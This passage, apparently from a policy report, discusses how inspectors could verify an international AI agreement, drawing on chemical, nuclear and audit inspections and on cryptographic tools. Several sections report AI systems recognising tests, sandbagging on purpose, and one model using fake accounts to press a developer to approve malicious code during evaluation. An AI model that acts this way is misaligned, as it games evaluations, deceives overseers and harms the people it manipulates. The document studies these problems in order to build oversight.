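| Where inspectors may go | The declared plant and its records | Mainly the declared plant | Any location, declared or not, under managed access |
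| Normal maximum length | 96 hours | 24 hours | 84 hours |
| Number a year | 40 | 190 | 0 |

Inspectors make scheduled and random visits with the state's cooperation, to check what it has declared. According to the American Chemical Society, the OPCW carried out more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014, including visits to weapons stores and destruction plants. By then, inspectors had visited just over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 industrial sites that states had declared, so a chemical company could go 17 years without an inspection.

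A challenge inspection is much more confrontational. The accusing state names a place and gives its reasons. According to NTI, an American non-profit working on nuclear and biological threats, the OPCW's Executive Council can block the visit by a three-quarters majority. That requires 31 of the council's 41 members to vote against the visit within 12 hours. Once inspectors reach the border, the host can dispute the boundary of the site but must let them inside within 108 hours. Including the 12 hours' notice before they arrive, the host may have five days before inspectors enter, the same as for a random visit to an ordinary plant.

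A five-day delay before inspectors enter is tolerable at a chemical plant, because residues soak into pipes and soil, and inspectors watch the exits in the meantime. But an AI company could wipe its servers on the first day. A challenge inspection for AI would need to preserve evidence from the moment the company is notified, perhaps by having an inspector who already works in the country seal the relevant logs.

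No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. In the convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but never asked for an inspection, probably because a request carries risks. An accuser may have to reveal how it got its information. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused state has moved the evidence, that state can claim to have been cleared. It might also respond with a challenge of its own. States therefore prefer to ask questions privately.

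In Syria, the OPCW instead sent fact-finding missions, which established whether chemical weapons had been used, so no state had to demand a challenge inspection. In April 2018 Syrian government helicopters dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma, killing about 43 people. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) described requesting a challenge inspection as uncharted territory. No state had done so in more than two decades, so the first request would itself have been a diplomatic event.

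An AI agreement could avoid much of this by giving each party a yearly quota of short-notice visits that it can use without accusing anyone. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles initially allowed each side 20 such inspections a year. Both countries used these visits routinely, so a visit did not signal a crisis.

### How many sites to inspect

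Suppose that the register lists 200 sites, that three are breaking the rules, and that the body can afford 40 inspections a year. If it chooses the sites at random, the chance of missing all three is:

(160 ÷ 200) × (159 ÷ 199) × (158 ÷ 198) ≈ 0.51

The first fraction is the chance that the first offender is among the 160 sites nobody visits, and the other two are the corresponding chances for the second and third offenders. The body therefore has a 49% chance of visiting at least one offender, and the same chance of detecting a breach if every inspection of an offender detects it.

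Inspectors will sometimes visit an offender and miss the breach. If they detect half the breaches at the sites they visit, each offender has about a 10% chance of being caught (a 20% chance of a visit times a 50% chance of detection), and the chance of catching at least one offender falls to 27%.

Inspecting more sites raises the chance of finding a breach, but slowly. If inspectors detected every breach at the sites they visited, the body would still need to visit 126 of the 200 sites to have a 95% chance of finding one. If they had a 50% chance of missing each breach, visiting all 200 would give only an 87.5% chance. Longer visits or better access may therefore be a better use of money than more visits.

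Targeted selection can help much more. The body might have leads from unexplained chip-hours in the ledger, an alarm on a power meter or a tip from an employee. Suppose it has 20 leads, uses half of its 40 visits to follow them up, and picks the other 20 sites at random from the remaining 180.

| Plan for 40 inspections | If every visit to an offender detects the breach | If half do |
|---|---|---|
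| All 40 at random | 49% | 27% |
| 20 leads, which include two of the three offenders, plus 20 at random | 100% | 76% |
| 20 leads, all false, plus 20 at random | 30% | 16% |

Good leads nearly triple the chance of success in the more realistic column, but false ones waste half the budget. Either way, the body should keep a substantial share of its checks random, because a careful offender will submit tidy declarations and leave no leads.

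The chance of detection also rises with time. If the same three sites cheated for five years and half the visits to them detected it, inspecting a new random selection of 40 sites each year would give a total chance of about 79%. That assumes the inspectors' failures are unrelated, but an offender who has fooled one team would probably fool the next in the same way, so the true figure would be lower.

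### What each level of access can test

Inspectors admitted to a company may still see very little of its model. They could have any of four levels of access, and the level they need depends on the claim they are checking.

| Access | Claims it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Refusals and filters work for ordinary customers | What the model could do without them |
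| A version without safeguards | How well the model performs a dangerous task | Whether the released version is protected |
| Internal records and staff | The supplier followed its procedures and monitors its own use of the model | Whether the records are complete |
| The weights, on a secure computer | Which model this is, and whether a little extra training brings out hidden abilities | How the company uses the model from day to day |

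Inspectors can show that a safeguard fails using only the public product. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested. But the effort needed was rising. Experts took about ten minutes to get past one model's biological-weapons safeguards, and more than seven hours to get past those of a model released six months later. A claim about safeguards should therefore state how many hours of expert attack they are claimed to withstand.

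To test claims about a model's capabilities, inspectors need a version without safeguards, because otherwise they could mistake a refusal for inability. Even then, their questions may not be hard enough to find the model's limits. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of METR's hardest software tasks through an API, which lets outside programs send requests to a model. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities. METR concluded that the model was roughly in line with the existing trend, based partly on extra information from Anthropic.

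By September, outside evaluation relied even more on company information. METR (2026) had ten business days of API access to Claude Mythos 5.1, including access to the model's reasoning, and ran a few tests of its own. Its main evidence was Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. This was probably a sensible use of ten days, but it means that the findings about what the model can do depend largely on whether Anthropic's numbers are right. Inspectors could check these by re-running a random sample of the benchmarks.

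Evaluators have begun to get internal records from several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape the companies' control. All four companies took part voluntarily, so a company with something to hide could have declined.

Weights are the most sensitive thing a supplier owns. Inspectors need to run agreed programs on them inside a computer that neither side can misuse, but they rarely need their own copy. The section on protecting secrets describes this kind of computer.

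### Is the tested model the deployed one?

A supplier could give inspectors a safer model than the one its customers use. Something similar happened in April 2025 on LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, which came second in the rankings. The version Meta released to the public came 32nd when LMArena later ranked it.

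Scher and Thiergart identify three main difficulties in evaluating another country's models: confirming that the tested model is the one customers use, keeping the process secure for both sides, and making the tests effective. For the first, they suggest running the test in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both parties have approved. Inspectors then compare the chip's fingerprint of the weights and code with the fingerprint from the computers that serve customers. Like the signed reports on workloads, this comparison is only as trustworthy as the chip.

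Inspectors need fingerprints of a model's settings as well as its weights, because a model with the same weights can behave differently with different standing instructions, filters, tools or time to think. They also need to know that the company uses the same settings everywhere. They could check this by drawing a sample of computers from the register and inspecting them without warning. The sample would support a conclusion about all the registered computers, by the same arithmetic as the halt test.

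Inspectors can run a cruder check without special equipment. They open ordinary customer accounts under other names, enter some of the test prompts into the public product and compare the answers with those from the inspection. The supplier should explain any large difference, but a small one could be due to chance or a routine update that the supplier forgot to register.

The Volkswagen scandal of 2015 showed that inspectors can miss cheating when they test only in the laboratory. The company's software recognised the standard emissions test and switched on the full pollution controls only then. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment in the boot.

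### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may start to behave differently during tests even if no one at the company intended it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, by contrast, required engineers to write software for that purpose.

In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13% of conversations in one set of automated tests. When the company's researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with this suspicion, the model behaved worse in some tests. Counting remarks alone would understate how often a model recognises a test, since it can do so without mentioning it.

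A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so the test could wrongly support a supplier's claim that the model behaves well. The model may also do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging, and this could wrongly support a claim that it lacks a dangerous capability.

Britain's AI Security Institute and its partners tried to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in an experiment published in December 2025. One team trained five models, some of which sandbagged in certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones did. When it looked only at the models' answers, it could not tell a good imitation of a weaker model from a real one. Looking inside the models was more promising. Brief training on a single correct example restored the hidden abilities every time, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging,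 so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Inspectors who want to establish what a model can do should ask for permission to train it briefly, which is more access than most evaluators get.

The problem can leave two competent parties in disagreement, as one of the institute's own tests shows. The institute tested Claude Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards and deliberately gave it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. The institute and Anthropic both found it the most aggressive of the models they compared, and newer models behaved better. But the two organizations disagree about whether training had improved the newer models or those models had noticed that they were being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's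 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Customers can expect the same good behaviour if it comes from training, but if the models recognised the test, the results are weak evidence of how they would act elsewhere. Inspectors could try to find out which explanation is right by making the test more realistic, for instance by building it from records of real work, or by suppressing the model's suspicion that it is being tested, as Anthropic did in 2025. They should also check the company's records of how the model has behaved in ordinary use.

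Models can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. In the four break-ins that Anthropic investigated, the evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. Inspectors who test a model without safeguards can therefore cause real damage. They should cut the test computers off from outside networks and check the isolation before they start, whatever they tell the model.

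### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models as of mid-July. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Its argument for this estimate consists of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit the harm in most of the cases considered. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also notes as a limitation that the models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

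In October, three METR researchers reviewed one section of Anthropic's Risk Report, working only from the company's internal version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but for different reasons. METR relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or on training them to behave well. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the same methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

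The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers could not have reached that conclusion from the public report alone.

The reason for a finding also affects how long it stays valid. If the risk was low because the models could not do enough damage, the finding no longer holds when a more capable model arrives. If METR had relied on the safeguards instead, the finding might have carried over to the next model. An inspection report should therefore give the reason for each finding.

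METR had much better access for a second study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also reviewed internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

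Anthropic's public and private reports also differed on the speed-up. The public report put it at less than a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". A company's safety commitments can depend on whether the speed-up exceeds such a number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

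The public could not check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A verification body could adopt that practice almost unchanged.

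Critics doubt that such an arrangement amounts to oversight. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic can withdraw its access at will. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Such ties might require an accountant to step aside from an audit.

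Anthropic has since partly addressed the complaint about access. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, it announced on 15 October that six METR staff were getting almost the same use of its internal tools and systems as its own risk team, and it has no veto over the risk analysis they publish. They can learn far more than visitors with an API. But Anthropic granted this access voluntarily, so Gyges's point about withdrawal still stands.

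### Interviews and whistleblowers

Staff know which logs are missing and whether the outside test was serious or a formality. Inspectors should interview them one at a time, without a manager or company lawyer in the room, and ask several people some of the same questions to look for contradictions.

In Iraq before the 2003 war, UN inspectors struggled to get private interviews with weapons scientists, many of whom insisted on having a government witness present or taping the interview. Some may have feared for their families. When an interviewee repeats the official account, inspectors can't assume that the person is lying or that they are free to say anything else.

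Baker and colleagues are unsure how well interviews would work, because that depends on how well accomplices can lie. They say better lie-detection technology might help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

Whistleblowers can tell inspectors about things no one had thought to ask about. The most useful tip for inspectors in Iraq came in August 1995, four years into their work, when Hussein Kamel, who had run the country's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over more than half a million pages of documents, which it said Kamel had hidden on a chicken farm, and admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents.

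The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know about a secret training run. Suppose each of them has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it that year is then 98% if 200 people know and 33% if 20 do. As AI agents take over more engineering work, a company may need fewer human accomplices, which would make whistleblowing a weaker safeguard.

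People who know of violations also need a safe way to report them. The European Commission opened a confidential channel for reports of AI Act breaches in November 2025, and California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. Neither would help an engineer in a secret state laboratory. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. Baker and colleagues therefore treat protection from state suppression as a design problem, and recommend channels that are narrow in scope and not public. An international body might have to resettle witnesses and their families abroad.

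A tip is a reason to inspect but not proof, because the source may be mistaken or hold a grudge. The body should look for records that would exist if the tip were true, and ask for them in a way that doesn't identify the source.

### How American audit inspectors got into China

Access is hardest to get from a rival government. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), an American regulator, must inspect the accounting firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges. For years it could not fully inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong because Chinese authorities cited state-secrets law, among other objections (DLA Piper, 2022).

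Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act in 2020. The act let the US securities regulator remove a foreign company from American exchanges if its government blocked inspections for three years in a row, according to The Trusted Professional's *PCAOB Secures Full Access to Inspect Chinese Audit Firms*. By December 2022 the regulator's list of companies at risk of removal had reached 173, including Alibaba, Baidu and JD.com, according to China Briefing's *US Securities Body Gains Full Access to Audit Records*.

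The PCAOB and the Chinese authorities signed an agreement on 26 August 2022. The PCAOB then sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to test whether the agreement gave it access in practice, using two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the board declared itself satisfied only after its inspectors had chosen the firms and audits without consulting the Chinese authorities, seen complete working papers with nothing blacked out, and been able to question the staff involved.

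On 15 December the board announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. *Chinese firms avert delisting as U.S. audit watchdog gets full inspection access* (Prentice, Xie and Heavey, 2022) reports that around 200 companies were no longer at risk of delisting.

In May 2023 the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits its inspectors had examined and in three of the four at PwC Hong Kong, meaning that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions. The board said such results were typical of a first inspection in a new country. That November it fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms $7 million in total, after finding that more than 1,000 people had shared answers to internal training tests.

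PCAOB chair Erica Williams said the access was possible only because of the leverage Congress had created (PCAOB, 2022). The threat worked because Chinese companies wanted American investors' money and Beijing had reason to help them keep it. Governments could similarly use AI suppliers' need for customers by making inspection a condition of selling a model in their markets. This would put pressure on both Chinese and American suppliers with many users in Europe or Southeast Asia. It would achieve less between the United States and China, because their companies sell few frontier models in each other's markets. It would not help inspectors get into military laboratories, because they have no customers.

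## Protecting secrets while allowing checks

Chinese officials kept American audit inspectors out for years, partly by arguing that the auditors' files might contain state secrets. A host can use that argument to hide a breach, but AI companies and governments do have secrets that would cause serious harm if leaked. An inspection agreement therefore has to settle in advance what a host may withhold and how inspectors will check compliance without it.

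### What a host may fairly protect

| Secret | Harm from a leak | The least a verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A thief could run the model without safeguards, and a rival would save the cost of training | A fingerprint of the weights, and the score from an agreed test run on the host's premises |
| Training methods | Rivals could build an equally capable model with less computing | The amount of computing used, and evidence that the run used the declared program |
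| Customer data | A foreign government could read what a hospital or ministry had asked the model | Totals, and a small random sample without names |
| Military uses | An enemy could learn what the system does and prepare for it | Evidence that the closed area holds too few chips to break the rule |
| Unpatched vulnerabilities | Criminals could attack before anyone had fixed the flaw | Proof that the finder told the people who can fix it, and when |

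The harm also depends on who learns the secret. A company may be willing to show an inspector how its filters work but not want the public to know, because some people want to get past them. Rival states also learn anything the public learns. With military uses, the host may not trust even the inspectors.

The EU's AI Act already gives different audiences different information. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes how suppliers give the authorities detailed technical documents, give companies that build on the model what they need to use it, and publish a summary of the training content. A verification body would need another category for other member governments, which are neither inspectors nor the public and may pose the greatest risk to a supplier's secrets.

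### Confidentiality rules in law

Before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, many people thought it might put confidential information at greater risk than any previous arms control agreement, according to IAI, an Italian international affairs institute. The negotiators responded with a separate document, the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. Under it, inspectors may request only the information they need and may not record anything irrelevant they happen to see.

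The OPCW's confidentiality policy, last revised in 2017, has three levels of classification (OPCW, 2017). "Restricted" covers information whose release would harm a state or company, such as routine declarations. "Protected" covers information whose release would cause substantial damage, such as inspection reports and unpublished production methods. "Highly protected" covers information whose release would cause serious damage, which may include samples, site photographs and customer lists. The state that supplies the information chooses the level. The organisation cannot lower it without that state's written consent, and the classification lasts for ever unless the state sets an end date. Staff cleared for a level may read only the documents they need for their work.

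Under the annex, all staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. A state gets 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see information about that state. If a state alleges a leak, the director-general must promptly investigate. The director-general can discipline staff and, in serious cases, lift their immunity from prosecution. A commission appointed by the member states hears disputes between a state and the organisation.

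An AI body could copy most of this, with two changes. First, it should send members summaries of its register, not the full entries. The OPCW routinely sends each state's declarations to all the other members so that they can judge compliance for themselves, but doing the same with the register would show every member where each copy of a supplier's weights was. Second, the body should avoid holding weights at all. The annex exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff, and under the same rule a supplier that lost a model worth billions of dollars would get no compensation from the body.

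The IAEA's standard agreement, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, is stricter about sharing information with other governments. The agency may not give what it learns to any state, though it may give specific information to its board, and it may publish summaries only if the states concerned agree. A state can also require inspectors to read especially sensitive design information on its own premises, as long as they can return to read it again. The same arrangement would suit descriptions of AI training methods.

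The same agreement lets a state object to an inspector at any time, even one it accepted years earlier. In September 2023 Iran used this right to bar several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. The chemical weapons rule, under which a state cannot object to an inspector once it has notice of an inspection, would suit an AI body better.

*Article 78* of the EU AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the law, including the Commission and national authorities, to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary and must delete it when they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under a confidentiality agreement. Kenya, for example, could try to negotiate such an agreement so that it can rely on evidence it has no power to collect itself.

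### Managed access in an AI company

Managed access means inspectors negotiate with the host over what they see, room by room if necessary. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows the host of a challenge inspection to remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and admit only one inspector to a sensitive area. The host can also have inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In return, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that anything hidden is unrelated to the suspected breach, for example by lifting part of a cover. It may not use these rights to conceal a violation.

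Most of these measures would also work at an AI company, but logging off the computers would hide most of the evidence from inspectors. Instead, a company employee could run searches that the inspectors choose, while the inspectors watch a screen that shows only agreed fields. To find out whether filters were off for some users, inspectors need to know how many unfiltered chats came through each route into the model, but they don't need to read the chats.

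Chemical inspectors have a similar arrangement for samples. The host may limit the analysis to checking for chemicals listed in the convention. The inspectors' instrument can run in a "blinded" mode, which compares the sample with a library of relevant chemicals and shows only matches, so inspectors don't see a factory's secret ingredients.

A closed military room needs a different solution. Suppose a defence ministry rents 500 of the 10,000 chips at a site and lets nobody see what it runs on them. Under the compute ledger's assumptions, 500 chips would need almost 16 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but only 19 months for 10²⁵. Inspectors could count the racks from the doorway, meter the power going in and check that no fast cables connect the room to the rest of the site. If the agreement set the limit at 10²⁶ operations, they could then leave the room alone, but if it set the limit at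 10²⁵, they would have to ask for more access or a smaller room.

The United States has negotiated similar terms for its own nuclear sites. When the president sent the Additional Protocol to the Senate, he included an arrangement listing "particular, but not all, measures" for protecting national security information, according to the *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, so inspectors could not know in advance every way the host might restrict their view. An AI body should ask for a complete list of these measures, because a host that invents new restrictions during a visit can use up the inspectors' time.

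### How to check a warhead without seeing it

Nuclear scientists have worked for decades on a harder version of the problem. If two countries agree to dismantle warheads, each will want proof that the warheads it is shown are real, but a detailed measurement would reveal how they work. The scientists' solution is an information barrier, a sealed device that takes the measurement and shows only a green or red light. In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos used one to measure a secret plutonium component in front of a Russian delegation.

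Such a device tests a few general properties, such as the mass of plutonium, so a crude fake might pass. In 2014 the researchers Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed comparing each object with a genuine warhead, in a way that reveals nothing about either. It works as follows:

1. The inspectors pick a warhead at random from a deployed missile, where the host would hardly keep a fake. This is the reference.
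2. The host secretly loads several identical sets of detectors with counts that are the mirror image of the reference's pattern. If neutrons passing through the warhead would add 3,200 counts at one point, the host preloads 1,800, to make 5,000.
3. The inspectors decide at random which set to use on the reference and which on the object under test.
4. Both sides read the detectors. If the objects match, every detector shows about 5,000, whatever the design.

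Random noise in a count of 5,000 is about √5,000, or 71. A fake that let through 3,600 neutrons instead of 3,200 would give a total of 5,400, which exceeds the expected 5,000 by more than five times the noise. The host cannot adjust the preloaded counts to suit the fake, because the reference might then fail. The noise also reveals nothing, provided that the preloaded counts vary randomly in the same way as real ones.

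Goldston, Glaser and colleagues tested the idea in 2016 on arrangements of metal cubes and could tell when someone had swapped some of the cubes. In 2018 a team at MIT used another physical method to distinguish mock warheads containing uranium from fakes. Neither team used a real warhead or faced a government trying to cheat.

Nobody has fully solved the problem of who supplies the equipment for inspecting warheads. The inspectors fear that the host has rigged the device to give a passing result, while the host fears that the device secretly records the warhead's design. Both would like to take the device apart afterwards, but the host can't let it leave once it has measured a warhead. A partial remedy is to build ten identical devices and let the inspectors pick one for the measurement and take the other nine home. If the host rigged one device, there would be a 10% chance that the inspectors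 used it, and if the host rigged several, it would probably be caught.

Simple electronics help as well. Moritz Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier around a 1970s processor of the kind used in the Apple II home computer. It has about 3,500 transistors, few enough for people to examine, while an Nvidia H100 has 80 billion. Its makers also could not have known that anyone would use it to measure warheads. AI inspectors can't test a frontier model on a 1970s processor, but they could use one as the only exit from the sealed computer and have it let out a few agreed characters. This would reassure the host about leaks, but the complicated chips inside the sealed computer could still give the inspectors a false result.

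A pass-or-fail barrier protects weights much better than it protects ideas. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so an inspector who used a dishonest test program to extract one bit a second would need about 500,000 years to steal them all. But a valuable training setting might be a single number, and an inspector free to choose the questions could identify it among a million possibilities with 20 yes-or-no answers. The host therefore has to approve every question in advance and limit how many there are.

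### Tools for models too secret to hand over

A secure enclave (the trusted execution environment described earlier) is the AI tool most like an information barrier. It can protect both the supplier's weights and the evaluator's secret questions:

1. Both sides examine the test program and confirm that it will release only the score.
2. The chip starts the program and signs a report with the program's fingerprint.
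3. Each side checks the report. The supplier then sends the key to its encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends its encrypted questions.
4. The enclave runs the test, releases the score with a fingerprint of the weights, and wipes its memory.

Nvidia has sold AI chips with this capability since 2023, and large models can run on them. The non-profit OpenMined worked with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute on an early trial. They used GPT-2, a small, old model, and public biology questions as stand-ins for the real secrets.

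Enclaves are weakest against someone with physical access to the computer. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix used equipment costing less than $1,000 to tap the memory of enclave systems from Intel and AMD. This let them extract secret keys and forge the enclaves' signed reports, which also undermined reports from Nvidia's chips. A supplier testing its own model in its own building has this kind of access. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters of computers that both sides can physically guard, which would make the attack harder but require a new building and constant supervision.

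Filing a fingerprint, as suppliers would do every day for their logs, needs no special chip. Cryptographers call it a commitment by cryptographic hash. If the document is easy to guess, though, the fingerprint gives it away. An inspector who knows that a file contains either "passed" or "failed" can compute both fingerprints and see which one matches. To prevent this, the supplier adds a long random number before computing the code:

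commitment = hash(random number, document)

A supplier can also commit to a huge file in pieces and later reveal one piece. It computes a hash of each piece, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains. For a trillion-weight model cut into two million pieces of one megabyte, proving that one piece belongs takes only 21 extra hashes, or 672 bytes. This shows only that the supplier hasn't changed the file since committing to it, so a log that was false from the start would still pass the check.

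Zero-knowledge proofs, the mathematical method mentioned earlier, could also show that a committed model really produced an answer. They are possible because checking a calculation can be much cheaper than doing it. A language model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers. To check that *C* is the product of the tables *A* and *B*, a verifier can pick a random column of numbers *r* and test whether

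A × (B × r) = C × r

For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes about a trillion steps and the test about 300 million. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number *p*, a wrong *C* has at most a 1/*p* chance of passing. In the zero-knowledge version, the supplier commits to the secret tables and proves that an equation of this kind holds for them.

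Producing a proof takes the supplier much longer than checking it takes the verifier. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a published system, took 388 seconds to produce a proof for one run of Llama-2-7B, a small model with 7 billion weights, and 2.4 seconds to check it. If the time rose in proportion to the weights, proving one run of a trillion-weight model would take over 15 hours. That is too slow for every customer's question but might be acceptable for a sample. With a suitable machine for each proof, a supplier could prove 59 randomly chosen answers in less than a day, enough to support the same 5% limit as in the halt test. The supplier would have to commit to all its answers before learning which ones the verifier had picked.

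Engineers are trying to shorten the delay in several ways. *Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs* replaces the full proof with spot checks, in which the supplier commits to the whole calculation and reveals a few randomly chosen parts. Committing takes 6 milliseconds and checking takes 12. But each proof includes about 1.7 megabytes of the model's real weights, so an inspector who ran thousands of checks could gradually collect much of the model. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so that many computers can share the work. Its proofs take up about 7 kilobytes per layer for layers 768 numbers wide, but large models have layers ten or twenty times as wide.

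*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a framework that supports DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. The size of the proof and the time needed to check it stay the same however large the model is. This helps the inspector, but the supplier still has to do more work for a larger model.

Proving how a supplier trained a model is harder, because training repeats such calculations trillions of times. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long a proof would take for models of up to 13 billion weights, but the researchers timed individual operations on artificial data and added up the times. They did not prove a complete training run.

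| Tool | What the verifier receives | Readiness for a frontier model in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Examination on the premises | Whatever the inspectors read and remember | Ready, if the host admits them |
| Hash commitment | A short code | Ready, and takes minutes for the largest models |
| Secure enclave | A score and a signed report | Usable between parties with some trust, but weak against an owner who tampers with the hardware |
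| Information barrier trusted by both sides | Pass or fail | Parts are in trials, and rival states have no agreed device |
| Zero-knowledge proof of an answer | Proof that the committed model gave it | Perhaps practical for small samples |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Proof that the run followed the declared program | Not practical |

Some of the missing equipment is now in trials. Amodo is building a pilot that records network traffic and re-runs work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It is also working on ways to prove that a computer's memory has been wiped. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks the verification equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Rival governments have more reason to trust equipment that has survived such attacks than equipment tested only by its maker.

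### Is inspection a cover for espionage?

This objection had its greatest consequences in 2001, when the United States raised it against a draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. The 1972 convention has no inspectorate, and its members had been negotiating since 1995 to add declarations, visits and investigations. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft, saying it would "put national security and confidential business information at risk". He meant American work on defences against germ weapons and the methods of drug and biotechnology companies. He also argued that the protocol would weaken export controls and wouldn't catch cheats, because the same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons and a small one is easy to hide.

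Supporters replied that the host would largely control what visitors saw, and that chemical companies had accepted more intrusive inspections. They also said it was unfair to complain that the visits were weak, since negotiators had weakened them partly to meet American concerns. Other countries, including America's European allies, wanted to continue but saw little point in a protocol without the United States. That September, The New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and a small germ factory from commercial parts. The American government called this defensive research. Some arms-control experts thought the bomblet might itself break the convention, but few foreigners could judge because the convention had no inspectors, and it still has none.

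Mahley's two arguments conflict, because inspectors need more access to catch cheats and less access to protect secrets. A draft that compromises between the two is open to both complaints. An AI agreement will face the same attack, though technical tools could weaken it somewhat. With a good information barrier, which biologists did not have in 2001, inspectors can get the answer to their question without seeing anything else.

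The fear of spying also has a factual basis. During the 1990s, American intelligence services used UN inspections in Iraq to spy on its military. The Washington Post reported in 1999 that American technicians had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system that relayed pictures from the inspectors' cameras, without the UN commission's knowledge. Intelligence about Iraq's security forces had little to do with the inspectors' mandate, but it was useful to the United States, which was bombing Iraq. The disclosures helped discredit the commission. In December 1999 the UN replaced it with one whose inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan from governments, but inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002.

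The Iraq inspections had depended on governments for staff, equipment and intelligence. Chemical weapons inspectors have worked under the confidentiality annex since 1997 without a comparable scandal. The worst known attempt to steal the OPCW's secrets came from outside the organisation. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers with Wi-Fi hacking equipment in a car beside its headquarters in The Hague. An AI register would attract even more capable thieves, which is another reason to leave sensitive records with the host.

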